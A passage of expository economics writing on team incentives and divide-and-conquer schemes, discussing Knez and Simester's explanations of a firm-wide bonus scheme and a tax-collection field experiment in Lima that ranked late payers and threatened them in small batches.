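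Knez and Simester offer two better explanations. The first, as Brandts and Cooper report it, is that the scheme covered everybody, which assured employees that colleagues in other units would match their effort. This fits the laboratory result that a modest increase can work as a signal. The second is that employees belonged to autonomous work groups whose members could monitor and pressure one another. We cannot tell from one company's turnaround which explanation is right, and both may be right. Brandts and Cooper also mention a study of steel plants by Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997), where a breakdown at one point could stop the whole line and improving a single point helped little.

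The clearest field test of divide and conquer comes from tax enforcement rather than team pay. For *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) worked with a district of Lima that could take action against only some of its late payers. Suppose two taxpayers each owe 1, enforcement would cost a late payer 1.5, and the authority can pursue only one of them. If both refuse to pay, each expects to lose 0.75, less than the 1 owed, so both refusing is an equilibrium. If one pays, the other is certain to be pursued, so both paying is also an equilibrium.

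The authority can remove the bad equilibrium by announcing whom it will pursue first. That taxpayer pays regardless of what the other does, which frees the authority to pursue the second, who then pays as well. The researchers applied this idea to 13,432 property taxpayers. They ranked the taxpayers, issued credible threats in small batches, and moved on to others as earlier ones paid. The method raised tax revenue.

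The case shows that an organisation can apply a ranking to thousands of people who have no contact with one another. It is weaker evidence about bonuses, because a threat that works costs the authority nothing, whereas a principal has to pay the first-ranked agent his large bonus every time the project succeeds. Taxpayers are also connected only through the authority's limited capacity, so they have no joint product and no colleagues whose higher pay they might resent.
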